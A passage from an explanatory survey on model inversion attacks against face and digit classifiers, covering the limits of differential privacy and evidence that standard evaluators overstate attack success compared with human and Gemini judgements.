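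Suppose an owner publishes one pixel's average brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, over a hundred photographs of one person. Replacing one photograph changes the average by at most 0.01. To hide one photograph at $\epsilon = 1$, the standard method adds random noise with an average size of 0.01, so the published value is still accurate. Hiding all hundred photographs would take noise with an average size of 1, which is the whole brightness range. Publishing a full image takes more noise in both cases, but hiding the person still takes a hundred times as much as hiding one photograph.

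Han and Wang, in *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, point out that the definition of differential privacy assumes an answer to the dispute, because it does not count learning about one record from other, similar records as a violation. That exclusion matches the smoking argument when the other records belong to strangers, but it leaves out the leak that matters when they are photographs of the same person.

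The owner could apply the guarantee to people instead of photographs, but this conflicts with the purpose of a face recogniser. Under such a guarantee, swapping all of a person's training photographs for a stranger's can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^\epsilon$. One such outcome is that the trained model correctly names a new photograph of the person. After the swap, a model for 530 people would give that name only about once in 530 times, so before the swap it can recognise the person with probability at most $e^\epsilon/530$, which is 0.5 per cent for $\epsilon = 1$. Recognising people 90 per cent of the time requires an $\epsilon$ of at least 6.2, which allows one person's photographs to change some probabilities by a factor of 477. This limit follows from the definition, so no training method can avoid it.

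The experiments so far have tested the weaker guarantee, which covers single records. *The Secret Revealer* explains the failure of the digit test in the previous section by noting that differential privacy does not explicitly aim to keep attributes of the training data secret. But each digit class contains thousands of examples by many writers, so the class average easily survives the noise, and that average is not private to any one writer. *GAMIN* also reports a test on digits, with $\epsilon = 2.9$ and a model accuracy of 89 per cent. The attacker's substitute imitated the protected model about as closely as an unprotected one, with fidelity scores of 0.74 and 0.73 respectively.

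Results on digits are therefore a poor guide to face recognisers trained on a few dozen photographs per person. In the *Robust Privacy* experiment on faces, DP-SGD sharply reduced attack accuracy, but it also made the model itself much less accurate. With so few photographs, noise that hides one of them also distorts their average, which both the attacker and the recogniser use.

### High scores that people do not confirm

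Whatever one counts as a breach, someone has to decide whether a reconstruction shows the right person. Human judgements are scarce. For *GAMIN*, 13 people tried to name digits reconstructed from five models. They could also answer that they were unable to decide, which counted as wrong. The table compares their answers with how often the attacker's substitute model assigned the images to the intended digit:

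| Attacked model, from simplest to most complex | Substitute model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 98% | 55% |
| Smaller fully connected network | 100% | 49% |
| Larger fully connected network | 100% | 28% |
| Smaller convolutional network | 74% | 27% |
| Larger convolutional network | 100% | 21% |

The substitute's output was almost useless for predicting what people recognised. Recognition also varied between digits. On the smaller fully connected network, all 13 participants recognised the 3, but only two recognised the 1. People slant a 1 at different angles, so its average is probably a blurred bar, while the curves of a 3 leave more to recognise. With 13 participants the percentages are rough, but recognition fell sharply from the simplest to the most complex model, and there was a similar drop in the 2015 face experiment.

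The substitute had guided the attack, so it could not provide an independent evaluation. Attack accuracy is measured with a separate evaluator for this reason, but that evaluator is normally trained on the same private photographs and for the same task as the attacked model. As with the fooling images described earlier, a pattern that makes the attacked model misidentify a face may therefore work on the evaluator too.

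Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, measured how often this happens. They showed each reconstruction to Gemini 2.0, Google's general-purpose image and language model, next to four real photographs of the target, and asked whether they depicted the same individual. For dogs, the question was about the breed. They treated Gemini's answers as the truth and re-judged 27 attack set-ups. The false-positive rate is the share of the images Gemini rejected that the usual evaluator accepted. The last column, calculated from the other three, gives the share of the evaluator's successes that Gemini rejected:

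| Attack, model and private data | Usual attack accuracy | Accepted by Gemini | False-positive rate | Successes that Gemini rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, ResNet-18, FaceScrub | 91% | 28% | 90% | 71% |
| IF-GMI, ResNet-18, FaceScrub | 96% | 34% | 95% | 65% |
| PLGMI, VGG16, CelebA | 99% | 74% | 99% | 26% |
| PPA, ResNeSt-101, dog breeds | 82% | 75% | 61% | 19% |

PLGMI is the attack by Yuan and colleagues, here with a generator trained on other CelebA faces. About a quarter of its successes were false. Its false-positive rate was much higher, at 99 per cent, because that rate is the share of Gemini-rejected images that the evaluator accepted, and the evaluator accepted almost everything. PPA's results on FaceScrub cast more doubt on the usual measure. The evaluator accepted 95 per cent of the images that passed Gemini's check and 90 per cent of those that failed it, so its verdict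 gave very little information about resemblance.

To show that the errors come from transferred patterns, Ho and colleagues compared PPA images that Gemini had rejected with ordinary photographs of strangers, each paired with a random name from the dataset. The usual evaluator assigned 89 per cent of the PPA images to the target, but fewer than 1 per cent of the strangers to their random names. This is strong evidence that the attacked model and the evaluator both respond to something that Gemini does not, but weaker evidence that the shared pattern is invisible. The attack selects faces that one network rates as similar to the target, so a rejected image may still have the right eyebrows or jaw. Photographs of people who look like the target would have been a fairer comparison.

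Gemini makes mistakes too. On real FaceScrub photographs, it matched 94 per cent of same-person pairs and wrongly matched 4 per cent of different-person pairs. Ho and colleagues also had four people judge each of 300 reconstructions, and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95 per cent of the images that people had accepted. It also accepted some that people had rejected, 15 per cent in one comparison and 23 per cent in another, so its figures may still overstate how well the attacks work.

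By the same human standard, the usual evaluator's false-positive rate was 44 per cent. This is much lower than the rates in the table, partly because the images came from a mixture of ten set-ups. The 44 per cent figure is the better estimate of how far the evaluator departs from human judgement, although leaving out the images on which people disagreed made the task easier.

The errors also change which defences look effective. On a ResNet-101 face recogniser, TL-DMI lowered attack accuracy, as usually measured, from 85 to 34 per cent, but it lowered the share of reconstructions accepted by Gemini only from 29 to 25 per cent. Negative smoothing lowered that share to 11 per cent. Ho and colleagues suggest that TL-DMI mainly stops false patterns from transferring, because the defended model keeps early layers trained on public images, while the evaluator's early layers were trained on the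 private ones. If so, part of the link between fragile models and low leakage in the previous section may reflect the evaluator's errors. TL-DMI probably still gives some real protection, since reconstructions from the defended model were also further from the private photographs when measured with FaceNet.

### The same images under a robust evaluator

A different remedy is to keep a classifier as the judge but train it to ignore tiny patterns, as Smith and colleagues did with the adversarially trained evaluator from the previous section. For the ResNet-152 models, the two evaluators gave the same PPA images these attack accuracies:

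| Attacked model | FaceScrub: usual | FaceScrub: robust | CelebA: usual | CelebA: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.823 | 0.463 | 0.459 | 0.518 |
| BiDO | 0.754 | 0.494 | 0.362 | 0.387 |
| Mixup | 0.488 | 0.331 | 0.256 | 0.294 |
| Adversarial training, stronger setting | 0.430 | 0.901 | 0.266 | 0.734 |

The robust evaluator is slightly less accurate on real FaceScrub photographs, at 93.3 per cent compared with 96.9, but this difference is far too small to explain the fall for the undefended model. The fall fits Ho and colleagues' finding that many of PPA's successes on FaceScrub depend on patterns that a different kind of judge does not accept. In their test of an undefended ResNet-152, the usual evaluator accepted 87 per cent of the images and Gemini accepted 30 per cent.

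On CelebA, the robust evaluator gave the undefended model a higher score than the usual evaluator did, 0.518 compared with 0.459, even though it was right on only 83.4 per cent of real photographs, compared with 91.2 per cent for the usual evaluator. If invisible patterns inflated the usual scores everywhere, the robust evaluator's score should have been lower. The size of the inflation must therefore depend on the dataset or on how the evaluator was trained, and a correction measured on FaceScrub may not apply elsewhere.

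The adversarially trained model's scores are much higher, perhaps partly because the robust evaluator gives higher scores to images with features like its own (see the previous section). But the usual evaluator may also fail to detect facial structure that is visible in those images. Smith and colleagues don't assume that either evaluator is correct. The most direct way to find out which is more accurate would be to ask people to match the images to photographs.
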